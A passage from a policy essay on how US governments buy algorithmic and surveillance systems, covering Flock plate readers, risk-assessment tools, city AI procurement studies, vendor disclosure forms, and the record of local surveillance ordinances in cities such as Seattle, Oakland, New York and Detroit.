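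In January 2026, it became harder to find out who had searched the data. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* quotes an email in which Flock said its network audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched or the reasons they entered. The company said this would protect investigations and officers' safety. But reporters had used search records to discover the immigration searches.

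Some cities have since reconsidered their license plate cameras, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). In San Diego, the ACLU's local affiliate and an immigrant group have asked a state judge to end the city's plate-reader contracts and order the cameras removed, according to Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026).

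### Whether legislation would have done better

Buying software displaces less debate than its critics think if legislatures also leave these choices to someone else. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court listed some of the state laws about risk scores. Kentucky requires judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, and Ohio requires its corrections department to "select a single validated risk assessment tool". As the court describes them, these laws settle whether officials will use a score, but not how the score should treat gender.

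In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress ordered the Justice Department to develop a tool that would classify every federal prisoner as a minimum, low, medium or high risk. Prisoners can earn credits by taking part in programs, and those in the two lower categories can generally use the credits to leave prison sooner. Senators argued over which crimes should make a prisoner ineligible, and voted down an amendment that would have added more. The act didn't specify the score that separates low risk from medium, so Justice Department officials had to choose it.

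The department published its tool, PATTERN, in July 2019, with separate scales for men and women. After hearing public comments, the department announced in January 2020 that it would stop counting a prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction. In 2022 it moved the cutoffs between risk levels, partly to reduce racial disparities. Like the senators' list of crimes, these changes affected who could leave prison early, but Congress didn't vote on any of the changes.

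The First Step Act is evidence against the idea that procurement keeps legislators from settling the numbers themselves. Legislators debated which prisoners deserved a chance at early release and left the statistics to the Justice Department. But the act required the department to review the tool, PATTERN, every year, publish the results and look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. Outsiders could see how PATTERN treated men and women and object to it, which Loomis's lawyers could not do with COMPAS.

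Legislatures can settle a value choice themselves when it is simple enough to state in a sentence. California law, for example, forbids police to share plate-reader data with federal and out-of-state agencies. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Flock let such agencies search data from California cameras anyway. If the allegation is true, a product setting overrode a choice that had been made in public, much as Florida's online form shut out relatives who were legally entitled to apply for benefits. California would then need someone to check the settings more than it would need another debate.

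### What a council could see in the contract

Judging by these cases, a council member who read only the contract would learn something about data sharing and storage but very little about how a score works.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Would the contract show it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system looks for | The vendor, sometimes with agency staff | The general purpose, but rarely the patterns it flags |
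| Outcome it predicts | The developer, sometimes with agency staff | Only if the specifications name it |
| Statistical model | The developer | Perhaps the type of model, but not its assumptions |
| Comparison group | Agency staff, from the vendor's options, or the vendor's default | Unlikely |
| Training data | The developer | Rarely in useful detail |
| Decision threshold | The vendor's default, unless staff change it | Unlikely, and almost never with the resulting errors |
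| How staff treat the output | The agency, a court or the legislature | Usually not; look in staff manuals, court rulings and statutes |
| How long police keep data | The police or the vendor's default, within any legal limit | Often, if the contract or an attached policy gives a period |
| Who can search the data | The police, using settings that the vendor designs and can change | The vendor's rights, but not the current settings |

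Better records could settle much of the disagreement over who makes these choices. Researchers could compare the settings of a sample of purchased systems with the vendors' defaults, then check whether officials recorded their reasons before signing. If most agencies had chosen their own thresholds and explained them, Coglianese and Lehr's condition that authorized officials specify the goals would hold. If cities with very different politics all used the same defaults, it would be hard to argue that local officials had decided anything. But a default can be a good choice, so keeping it would be suspicious mainly where nobody had recorded a reason.

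To learn whether debate would change the choices, researchers could show officials and residents the tradeoff behind a threshold, such as 30 wrongful flags for each additional fraud caught, and ask them to set the threshold themselves. If they mostly kept the vendor's number, the purchase would have denied them a chance to discuss it but probably wouldn't have changed the policy. If they changed it, researchers could then compare their choice with similar cutoffs that agencies set by regulation after public comment.

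## Who sees a system before it is bought

Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the open-records study that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, suggests that residents usually can't find out which value choices a system contains. Only one of 42 agencies, Allegheny County, answered the records requests in full, even though they had chosen widely used and well-reviewed programs. People who trust ordinary oversight assume that officials, or at least a persistent resident, can find out what those choices are.

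Some of the refusals rested on overbroad claims of trade secrecy. But Brauneis and Goodman don't think trade secrets were the biggest obstacle, because residents rarely need the code. They need to know what the government wanted the program to do, how the vendor built it and whether anyone tested it, and many agencies had no records of this.

Open-records laws also don't directly cover private vendors, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out. If an agency never asked a vendor how it chose a threshold, a resident who requests that information from the agency will probably get nothing. Residents may not be able to get the contract either. NFOIC (2022), a coalition of open-government groups, reviewed the records laws of all fifty states and reported that governments often withhold contracts for "smart city" technology.

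The 2018 study shows what residents could learn about programs governments already had, but not what officials knew before they signed the contracts. Researchers have since interviewed the officials.

### What officials see in a full purchase

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation departments. The researchers asked them to describe a purchase step by step, then compared their accounts with the cities' purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies. Five of the seven cities couldn't develop AI themselves, so they depended entirely on outside suppliers.

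A full competitive purchase has six steps. Staff plan what they need and consider whether software could provide it. They publish a request for proposals, and vendors respond with detailed offers. A group of employees scores the offers and picks a winner. The city and the winner agree on a contract. The vendor sets up the system and staff start using it. After that, someone has to check whether it works.

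One procurement specialist showed the researchers how her city had scored offers for an earlier technology purchase. Ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan. They then met to choose three finalists to demonstrate their products. A city could add a criterion about wrongful fraud accusations to such a scorecard, but someone on the staff would have to think of it.

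Only some of the cities required a council vote on every contract. In the others, staff could complete a purchase without one. A resident who reads a request for proposals might learn that the city wants software to detect fraud, but at that stage nobody knows which product the city will buy or how that product defines fraud. Once the city has picked a product, the council vote may be the public's only chance to object before the city commits to it.

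The officials who buy these systems may not know much more. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. After a system turned out to cause harm, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract entitled it to five support phone calls.

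IT departments usually checked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other software. They didn't typically ask whether it worked as claimed, or whether the vendor had tested it on people like the city's residents. The usual checks make sense for ordinary software, which buyers generally assume does what its programmers intended, but are a poor fit for software that makes predictions. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give wrong answers.

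Three cities had set up separate reviews for AI, in which trained staff assessed a product's risks before the city acquired it. In one of these cities, a vendor told an IT director, whom the researchers call Rebecca, that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under city policy, so she turned the product down.

This is roughly what Coglianese and Lampmann hope procurement officers will do. But Rebecca could refuse because her city's council had adopted a policy requiring the review. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

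### Purchases that skip steps

Many AI tools never go through the full process. The main alternatives are:

| Route | How the government gets the tool | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase under a cost limit | A department buys something below a set price | Competition between vendors and, in some cities, a council vote |
| Purchasing card | An employee pays with a government-issued card | Competition and contract negotiation |
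| Free tool or trial | An employee signs up online | The whole purchasing process |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides the tool | Competition and often review by the purchasing department |
| Cooperative purchasing | The government buys under a contract that another government negotiated | A new competition and usually a new negotiation |
| Update to existing software | The vendor adds an AI feature to a product the government already uses | Any new decision to buy |

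Cost limits save cities from wasting time on a competition for every small purchase, and one procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that they let her city concentrate on its riskiest projects. But they use price as a proxy for risk, and a cheap system can contain the same value choices as an expensive one.

The limits also affect what a city's own specialists know. In one city, the IT department often learned about cheaper tools only after another department had bought them. An employee elsewhere said the city had never purchased "anything AI related", but colleagues said it had. These gaps are avoidable, since another city in the study sent everything involving an outside company, including donations, through a central review.

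A cost threshold for council votes can weaken a council even when it knows what it is voting on, as happened in Denver. In 2024 the city installed 111 of Flock Safety's license-plate readers in a pilot program. Mayor Mike Johnston's office proposed a two-year extension, then asked the council to vote it down after residents objected. The council unanimously rejected it in May 2025. According to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*, the mayor's office left the cameras up and signed a new contract for just under $500,000, the threshold for a council vote. In October it extended the contract by five months at no cost, again without a vote.

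Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025) reported that residents packed a town hall to protest the renewal. The problem was the council's lack of a vote rather than a lack of disclosure, since residents already knew about the cameras. The contract cost less than $500,000, so it did not need council approval.

The opposition still had some effect. Under the October extension, Flock would owe Denver $100,000 each time the city's data reached a federal agency, and police could search the data only in connection with certain crimes, not immigration. The mayor's office credited the cameras with 352 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles, and one council member said the new protections satisfied him. The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) reported that the council voted 7 to 6 on March 31, 2026, to replace Flock with 50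 cameras from another company, Axon, for $150,000. A contract that size wouldn't have required a council vote on cost alone. Denver ended up with fewer cameras and a different vendor, but the council approved them before the city's surveillance task force had finished working on rules.

Police officers can use a system on a free trial without even their chief knowing. BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, once offered a free trial to almost any law enforcement officer who signed up. BuzzFeed also published a list, based on data from a confidential source, of 1,803 public agencies whose employees had apparently used Clearview. When reporters asked the agencies, 335 confirmed that employees had run searches. According to ID Tech Wire, 34 of those agencies hadn't known about the searches.

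The true share could be higher or lower. Biometric Update reports that 210 agencies denied using the software and 1,161 never replied. An agency that had lost track of its officers' searches might have been too embarrassed to answer, or might have denied them in good faith. Some searches were only tests, such as a police chief trying the software on photos of himself.

Donated software can be as consequential as purchased software. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". Because the city paid nothing, a cost limit would never have triggered a review of the software.

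In cooperative purchasing, one state typically holds a competition and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can use. This saves money, and a small town may get better terms than it could negotiate alone. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that the practice can lock many governments into the same terms. If the first state didn't ask how a system sets its threshold, the governments that copy its contract may not ask either.

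States seem to buy a lot of AI through cooperative purchasing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sent records requests to agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia, searched state contract databases, and found 621 state contracts for AI or automated decision-making. States negotiated more than four in five of these contracts through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative purchasing program run by state procurement officials, according to the Federation of American Scientists. EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) argues that purchasing rules built around competition and efficiency don't provide the oversight that AI needs.

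The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that states signed most of these contracts without a competitive process. The state joining a contract held no competition of its own, but another state usually had, run by officials who didn't answer to the people the software would affect in the joining state. EPIC's method may make cooperative purchasing look more common than it is, because large shared contracts are easier to find in a state database than a department's small purchases.

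Cities get some AI without purchasing it. Six employees told Johnson and colleagues about trouble turning off AI features that vendors had built into software their cities relied on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Many of the tools that take these shortcuts don't make official decisions. Johnson and colleagues asked about any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the examples they heard included chatbots, coding assistants and software for planning snow plow routes. Buying a tool to help draft emails probably doesn't settle a policy question. General-purpose tools are harder cases when staff start using them for official decisions, because a chatbot subscription costs the same whether a caseworker uses it to fix grammar or to summarize evidence about a child.

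### What vendors tell their customers

Local governments have tried to get better information from vendors by asking them all the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, which began in 2023 and has grown to more than 600 public agencies, publishes a form called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. An agency can require the form when vendors compete for a contract or ask for it in an early conversation. The coalition also keeps a public registry of completed forms.

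In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored how much each form disclosed about several topics, using a 1-to-3 scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, and then settled their disagreements.

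Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Ten forms got the middle score, usually because the vendor named a type of data, such as old permit files, without saying which cities it came from. A buyer couldn't tell from such an answer whether the people in the data resembled its own residents.

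Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though eighteen of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Vendors that did give numbers often left out what a buyer would need to interpret them. For instance, one claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". As the unemployment fraud example showed, software can be 90 percent accurate while most of the people it flags are innocent. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products on the same test.

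This is partly because vendors treated the form as advertising. The registry is public and searchable, and a small vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a manager, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain. Some buyers also preferred this kind of answer. A city finance specialist said she didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

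Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, the federal open-records law. Small companies without lawyers were especially nervous. Another vendor said it wouldn't describe its methods on the form because "that's our edge".

Other vendors didn't have the answers. Many build their products on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data went into it. To find out, a city would have to ask the company that made the model, which may have no contract with the city.

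Vendors' fear of publicity makes it hard to inform both officials and residents about these systems. A confidential form might get officials fuller answers, but residents couldn't read them, and a council couldn't easily discuss them in public. Confidentiality also might not help much. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often refused to answer cities' direct questions, including requests for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. Vendors expect anything they send a government to become public eventually, so they may treat a confidential request much like a public one.

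Some officials would also be unsure what to do with better answers. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for a standard statistical measure of how well their models fit the data, then having no idea whether the number was good. The coalition's form doesn't set a minimum for accuracy or a maximum for errors, because how many errors to accept is a value choice on which cities may reasonably differ. But a city that doesn't realize it has to make this choice will probably accept whatever the vendor reports.

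Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are still useful for starting a conversation. A clear description of a product's purpose helps an agency rule out software that doesn't fit, and a vague answer shows the agency what to ask about next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could then ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. A privacy specialist recalled that one vendor answered openly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to treat the form as a trap.

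The researchers recommend judging quality through independent audits, trial runs and tests that governments conduct themselves. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

### How far the interviews and forms can be trusted

The seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied aren't typical. The researchers started with their own professional contacts and asked employees to introduce them to others, partly because officials were reluctant to talk to strangers. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 people, and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. Most American local governments are much smaller and have fewer specialists. Employees in the smaller cities also felt less prepared to buy AI, so the typical local government may know less about its software than the study suggests.

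Interviews like these are good evidence that the shortcuts exist and of how they work, but they can't show how often governments use them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI outside the formal process. This is plausible because so many tools are free or cheap, but the researchers didn't count purchases. They also didn't interview vendors or residents.

The FactSheet study is biased in a different way, because its vendors had chosen to join or work with a coalition that promotes disclosure, and had filled in the form. Vendors that avoid such groups probably disclose less. But the scores measure what vendors wrote in a public document, and some may have told a customer more in a meeting. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition while studying it, which gave them access but may have made them more sympathetic to its form.

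### Counting the purchases that avoid a vote

Nobody appears to have counted how many government AI purchases happen without a public vote. The closest figures come from the ACLU of California's *State of Surveillance in California* (2015), which covers surveillance technology. Between June and November 2014, ACLU researchers searched public records from all 58 California counties and 60 cities and identified 180 surveillance programs. For more than 100 of them, the researchers either found no evidence of a public hearing or found that officials had approved the program on a consent calendar, as Oakland's council did with its surveillance hub. They found evidence of public debate for fewer than 15 percent of the programs.

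Even when local officials did vote on a purchase, they and the public sometimes had little information about the technology. San Jose's council agenda listed a request to accept $983,000 in federal money, but the plan to spend some of it on a drone appeared only in an attachment. Sacramento County approved more than $300,000 for "wireless tracking equipment", which the ACLU believes was a device for locating cell phones. After Santa Cruz's council approved license-plate readers, one member admitted having been "asleep at the wheel" about the risks to civil rights and said better information might have changed the vote.

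Ventura's police, by contrast, discussed a $93,000 video system with neighborhood councils before buying it, and explained the limits they would put on its use.

These figures support Crump's argument that Seattle, Oakland and San Diego weren't unusual, at least within California. But the ACLU of California was campaigning for surveillance ordinances at the time, and it counted a program as undebated if it couldn't find a record of a debate. Some hearings may have left no record online. Some programs may also have left no trace, which would make the true share of debated programs even lower. The figures are also more than a decade old and cover mostly cameras, plate readers and similar equipment. A police department's purchase of a drone may attract more or less attention than a welfare office's purchase of a risk score.

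EPIC's database is newer and covers more kinds of software, but it records contracts, not votes, and only votes bear directly on whether the public had a say. An agency that skips a competition does not necessarily skip a vote. A state agency can use another state's contract after its own legislature has debated the program, and a city council can vote on a contract that no other vendor competed for.

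A better count would start with a random sample of local governments, including small ones, and list every decision system they use. Besides contracts, researchers would need purchasing-card statements, records of donations, lists of features that vendors had added to existing software, and some way of finding free accounts. A state auditor with the legal power to demand records could do this more thoroughly than academics who depend on volunteers. For each system, the auditor could note whether elected officials voted before staff began using it, whether the vote was on a consent calendar, and whether the documents mentioned choices such as the outcome the system predicts or its threshold.

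Any count of AI tools bought without a vote should separate decision systems from writing aids and other office software. If nine in ten AI tools were bought without a vote, but nearly all of those were notetakers and email assistants, ordinary oversight might be working well. Critics of procurement would have much stronger evidence if nine in ten systems that flag benefit fraud or rank families by risk were bought that way.

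Even a complete count would show only whether officials voted, not what they understood. Researchers could interview council members shortly after each vote and ask what the system does, what happens to people it flags by mistake and who chose its settings. They could put the same questions to the agency staff who ran the purchase. If staff could answer and council members couldn't, the information would be reaching the government but not its elected officials, and better briefings might fix that. If neither could answer, the city would have to get the information from the vendor before council members could cast an informed vote.

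## Whether surveillance technology ordinances change what cities buy and use

Supporters of surveillance technology ordinances want council members to have this kind of information in writing before they vote. Seattle passed an early version in March 2013, a month after its mayor ended the police drone program, and at least 16 local governments had such a law by April 2021. Researchers have mostly studied what these laws require and whether cities follow them. They know much less about whether the laws change which technology cities buy and use.

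### The parts of an ordinance

Advocates often treat Oakland's ordinance as the model. *Local Police Surveillance* (Fidler, 2020) describes its steps, which are much the same as the ones San Diego planned: an impact report, a use policy, a recommendation from an appointed board, a council vote at a public hearing, and annual reports. Oakland's police must notify the board, the Privacy Advisory Commission, before they seek money for a tool. Most cities with these laws have no such commission and leave the entire review to the council.

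Under the ordinances, the police draft rules for their own use of surveillance technology, whereas a federal agency usually writes rules for other people, such as factory owners. The council then approves or rejects the draft. Few councils could write a policy for every new product, so it makes sense for the police to do it, but this leaves councils dependent on what the police choose to tell them.

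| Part | What it is for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of surveillance technology | Decides which tools need review | It leaves out software, or takes in so much that staff spend their time on Zoom |
| Trigger for approval | Makes the agency ask first | It covers purchases but not grants, gifts or borrowed equipment |
| Surveillance impact report | Tells the council what the tool does, costs and risks | The agency that wants the tool writes the report |
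| Use policy | Limits how staff use the tool and its data | The wording is too vague to rule anything out |
| Hearing and vote | Lets residents object and makes elected officials responsible | It comes after the agency has committed itself to a product |
| Annual report | Lets the council check what happened | The agency publishes it late, or says almost nothing |
| Exceptions | Let police act in an emergency | They cover ordinary police work |
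| Enforcement | Gives someone the power to make the agency comply | Nobody can sue, or a court has no way to undo the purchase |

### How one weak part can defeat the rest

Seattle's 2013 ordinance covered hardware and largely ignored software. In 2016 it emerged that the city's police had acquired Geofeedia, a program for monitoring social media, without telling any of the officials city law required them to inform. The ordinance also let police use surveillance technology temporarily without the council's approval if they had reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than a warrant requires. Nobody could enforce the ordinance in court. The council rewrote it in 2017.

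A better definition solved only part of the problem. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) focuses on Seattle's 2017 ordinance and compares it with efforts in five other cities. The researchers found notable cases in which city employees hadn't recognized that a technology covered by the law relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council could therefore review a camera system carefully without discussing the software inside it. A license-plate reader, for example, uses software to turn a photograph into a plate number, and a misread plate can lead police to stop the wrong driver. Young and colleagues want laws to distinguish more finely between types of analytic systems and cities to add risk assessment tools to the review.

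These ordinances probably don't cover many of the systems that decide who gets a benefit or how long someone spends in prison. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* (2021), by Rebecca Williams, reviews 16 of the laws. Many define surveillance technology as anything that can collect or analyze "audio, visual, digital, location, thermal, biometric, or similar information" about identifiable people. A lawyer might argue that "digital" information includes the answers that go into a COMPAS risk score. But a corrections department that doesn't think of its risk score as surveillance is unlikely to submit it for review.

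Broad definitions cause trouble too. San Francisco had to amend its rules on facial recognition after realizing that they covered the iPhones city employees carried. Cities usually address such problems by listing exclusions, but these can create new gaps. Many laws exclude "cameras attached to government property", which could exempt a powerful camera on a city streetlight from review.

The exceptions for police are often broader still. Williams found that only four of the 16 laws covered every department and exempted no law enforcement technologies or investigations. Fourteen had exceptions, such as for emergencies, software patches and large events. Two Berkeley law students, Tyler Takemoto and Ari Chivukula, also reported exceptions for police in a 2021 white paper for the university's technology law clinic. According to a WIRED passage reposted by MesaZona (2021), they found that police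 in six places, including Cambridge and Palo Alto, didn't have to follow the restrictions when carrying out a warrant or responding to a crisis.

Police need some way to act quickly in an emergency, such as using a drone when someone has taken hostages, without waiting for the next council meeting. But officers may describe a foreseeable event, such as a planned protest, as an emergency and then keep the equipment. Williams suggests letting police use a tool in an emergency but forbidding them to keep the data, with extra penalties for using the exception to avoid review. EFF likewise wants emergency clauses narrow enough that they don't "swallow the rule".

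An ordinance can also fail because it covers only some of the ways a city can get a tool. Chicago's police bought cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate people's phones, partly with money seized in drug cases. That money didn't go through the council's budget, and council members knew nothing about the devices for four years. Ten of the 14 ordinances Fidler studied explicitly cover federal money, a provision that would have applied to the grants in Seattle and Oakland. The ACLU (2021) model bill also covers donations, so it would have required a vote on the predictive policing software that Palantir gave New Orleans.

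Another gap is that five of the laws Williams reviewed didn't apply to tools police already owned, even though a city passing its first ordinance may have bought most of its surveillance equipment years earlier. EFF thinks a council should review those tools too, and that police should have to stop using any the council rejects.

Vendors can weaken a review by making the police sign nondisclosure agreements. Baltimore's police promised the FBI that in court they would disclose nothing about their cell-site simulator except the evidence it produced. Prosecutors there dropped a case rather than explain how officers had found the defendant. Police who have signed such an agreement can't write an honest impact report. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) lists only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs as having banned these agreements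 outright. Fidler's longer article also includes Seattle, whose law lets officials disclose information in response to a court order.

Cities fought hardest over residents' right to sue. The shorter review lists eight places that let residents sue in at least some circumstances, and the longer article lists nine. Oakland, Cambridge, Somerville and Lawrence allow suits fairly freely. Several others require residents to notify the government first and give it time, typically about 90 days, to fix the violation. Palo Alto forbids these lawsuits. Cambridge's drafters included a right to sue, removed it, restored it with a notice requirement after residents complained, and finally dropped the requirement.

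The remedies a resident can win also matter. In Seattle a court can only order the city to comply, while Berkeley caps damages at $15,000. Oakland allows full damages and legal fees, which makes it easier for someone without much money to find a lawyer. The ACLU also wanted to make violations by government employees a crime, but only Santa Clara County and Davis adopted a version of this, and only for intentional violations.

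If people could not sue over violations, the council would have to enforce the law itself. It could refuse to renew a contract or cut the police budget, but only if it discovered the violation and was willing to confront the police department over paperwork.

### What the early reviews found

In 2020 Fidler checked what had happened in all 14 places:

| Status | Places |
|---|---|
| Active, with approvals, revised use policies and annual reports | Santa Clara County, Oakland, Davis |
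| Active, with approvals and annual reports | Seattle |
| Active, but only reporting so far | Cambridge, Berkeley, San Francisco |
| Inactive | Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs, Palo Alto |
| Too new to judge | Madison, New York City |
| Could not verify | Nashville |

Seven of the 14 were active, on average two and a half years after passing their laws. Fidler found this promising. The inactive places tended to be smaller, and their police may not have tried to buy anything that needed review. But the test for being active is lenient, since three of the seven active cities had produced only reports so far.

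The best evidence that ordinances change something is in the first row of the table. Officials in Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis made agencies revise their use policies. In December 2020, Oakland's council approved police drones but limited the department to models with the capabilities its policy allowed, and barred it from spending city money on the drones. The department would probably not have chosen those limits itself, though the council could have imposed them without an ordinance.

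A few months later, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, published its own assessment, *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021). It counted at least 25 local governments with laws about police technology. Thirteen had restricted facial recognition, and 15 had general rules on acquiring or using surveillance technology. DeGroff and Cahn concluded that the general laws had, at least at first, made police surveillance more transparent and given cities more control over it.

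Cambridge gives some idea of what a council can learn. The city's second annual report, in February 2020, ran to 62 pages and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 departments, including 26 that the police used. At a committee meeting that October, council members asked for more information about ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert police. They wanted to know how many arrests it led to, how quickly officers responded, and how many shots reported by residents the system had missed. They asked without a scandal to prompt them, whereas nobody on Oakland's council asked questions like these about the Domain Awareness Center in 2010.

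Other cities published much less. Fifteen of the laws Williams reviewed required annual reports, but in April 2021 Williams could find 2020 reports for only five places. Palo Alto's contained almost no information. BART, the Bay Area's transit system, called a tool cost-effective without comparing it to anything. Seattle relied on a lack of complaints to judge a tool's effect on equity, but people who don't know that a camera recorded them have no reason to complain. Williams still thought Seattle's reports were the most comprehensive and the easiest to find.

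Seattle's reviews were also slow. The city was still struggling to carry out its 2017 ordinance two years after passing it, according to Government Technology's *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight* (2019). Cambridge's list suggests one reason for such delays. It included the state motor vehicle registry's website and TweetDeck, a program for reading Twitter. Reviewing each one takes time that officials could spend on a tool that tracks people.

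These reviews provide little information about refusals. BART, Berkeley, Oakland, Santa Clara, San Francisco and Seattle had all reviewed license-plate readers, and Williams thought all six had approved them. Councils may have improved the terms, or police may have asked for something they knew the council would accept. But the result fits the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's prediction that the review process would mostly produce approvals. It also fits Brian Hofer's remark, quoted by the coalition, that no proposal had been permanently rejected.

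Several cities with ordinances have banned facial recognition, but their councils did it by passing separate legislation or adding a ban to the ordinance, not by turning down a request after reading an impact report. Fidler sees this as a sensible division of labor, in which a council settles the biggest questions by law and uses the review process for everything else. The bans therefore aren't good evidence about the review process.

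All of these studies are several years old, and two date from 2020 and early 2021, when many of the laws had barely taken effect. DeGroff and Cahn said it would take longer to find out whether transparency reduces surveillance.

### New York's police and the inspector general

New York's city council can't vote on police surveillance tools because of the way the city divides power, so its 2020 law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, relies on disclosure. The act requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy" for each technology and the city's inspector general for the police to audit those policies every year. The audits provide an unusually good record of whether the police complied.

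The first audit, the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), found that the police had grouped similar technologies under a single policy, which made it hard to tell what each one did. The inspector general made 15 recommendations, including that the police write a separate policy for each tool, name each outside agency that could receive its data, and explain how the tool might affect protected groups. The police rejected most of the recommendations.

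The next audit examined five technologies that the police introduced in 2023: a robot dog called Digidog, a security robot, a GPS tracker, a mobile fingerprint-checking app and an augmented-reality phone app. The police hadn't issued new policies for them. They added notes to existing policies for four, and covered Digidog under a policy for cameras. The inspector general accepted that the four were new uses or improvements of technology the police already had, but found that the notes left out information the law required and that Digidog needed its own policy. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford lawyers, had asked for the investigation, and said in *NYPD Violated Surveillance Technology Rules* that its findings confirmed the city had broken the law.

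The third audit, in December 2024, was about drones. amNewYork reported that the police had been flying more of them without following their own rules on supervision. The published policy also did not describe everything the drones could do. This time the police accepted all ten recommendations.

In May 2025 the New York City Council amended the POST Act to require separate policies for distinct technologies, a record of which outside agencies receive data, and audits of facial recognition. By February 2026 the police had rewritten every policy. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists eight recommendations from the first audit that the police initially rejected but have since carried out, partly carried out or agreed to.

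This is some of the best evidence that the wording of an ordinance matters. The police resisted those eight recommendations while they were only advice, and largely stopped resisting after the council put several of them into law. The change also took more than five years, and it required an official auditor to find the gaps and a council willing to act on the findings.

New York's police still refuse to give the inspector general the parts of their vendor contracts that govern who can access data and how long vendors keep it. A contract can let a company share data even when a police department has turned sharing off, as the ACLU found with Flock. Even a complete set of published policies could therefore mislead New Yorkers about who sees their information.

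The audits also don't show whether the police use less surveillance. The department has told the inspector general in its twice-yearly updates that it hasn't acquired any new technology. The law may have made the police more cautious about buying technology. But they could also add substantial features to existing systems, as they did in 2023, without reporting a new technology.

### ShotSpotter in Detroit

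Detroit's surveillance ordinance took effect in June 2021. It requires a department to publish a report on a surveillance tool's purpose, capabilities and effects on civil liberties at least 14 days before public meetings about the contract. In 2022 the city approved contracts for ShotSpotter, including a $7 million expansion. A group of residents and a nonprofit, the James and Grace Lee Boggs Center, sued, arguing that the city hadn't followed the ordinance.

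The city argued that the residents had no right to sue, but the trial court rejected that argument, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) dissent. One of the city's lawyers also argued that the council itself didn't have to follow the ordinance, as reported in BridgeDetroit's *Detroit’s lawyer says City Council doesn’t need to follow surveillance law*. The judges also had to consider whether the ordinance applied to technology the city had "previously approved", according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025).

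The Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) ruled for the residents two to one in October. The city had posted its report less than two weeks before the council discussed the contract, according to *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*. But the judges sent the case back to the trial court without canceling the contracts, writing that "it is not at all clear there is any remedy", BridgeDetroit reported. The city's top lawyer said police could keep using ShotSpotter. The expansion contract was already due to expire in June 2026.

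The residents won after three years, when most of the contract term had passed. The Detroit Metro Times notes that the court published its decision, which makes it binding on Michigan's lower courts, so the victory may still help others. The ruling confirms that a city has to follow its own ordinance, but a department that breaks the 14-day rule may lose very little. Local activists want to add a claw-back provision to the ordinance. Voiding any contract that a council approves without a timely report would give departments a strong reason to publish on time, although it could also punish a blameless vendor.

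Nobody knows whether a few more days would have changed the council's vote in 2022. Detroit's police later said they would seek bids to replace ShotSpotter. That plan gives residents and council members a chance to reconsider. At a committee meeting about it, council member Denzel McCampbell told police officials he was "very skeptical about surveillance technology", and he has said that violence prevention programs should get more money instead. The contract's expiration would probably have forced this discussion even without the lawsuit.

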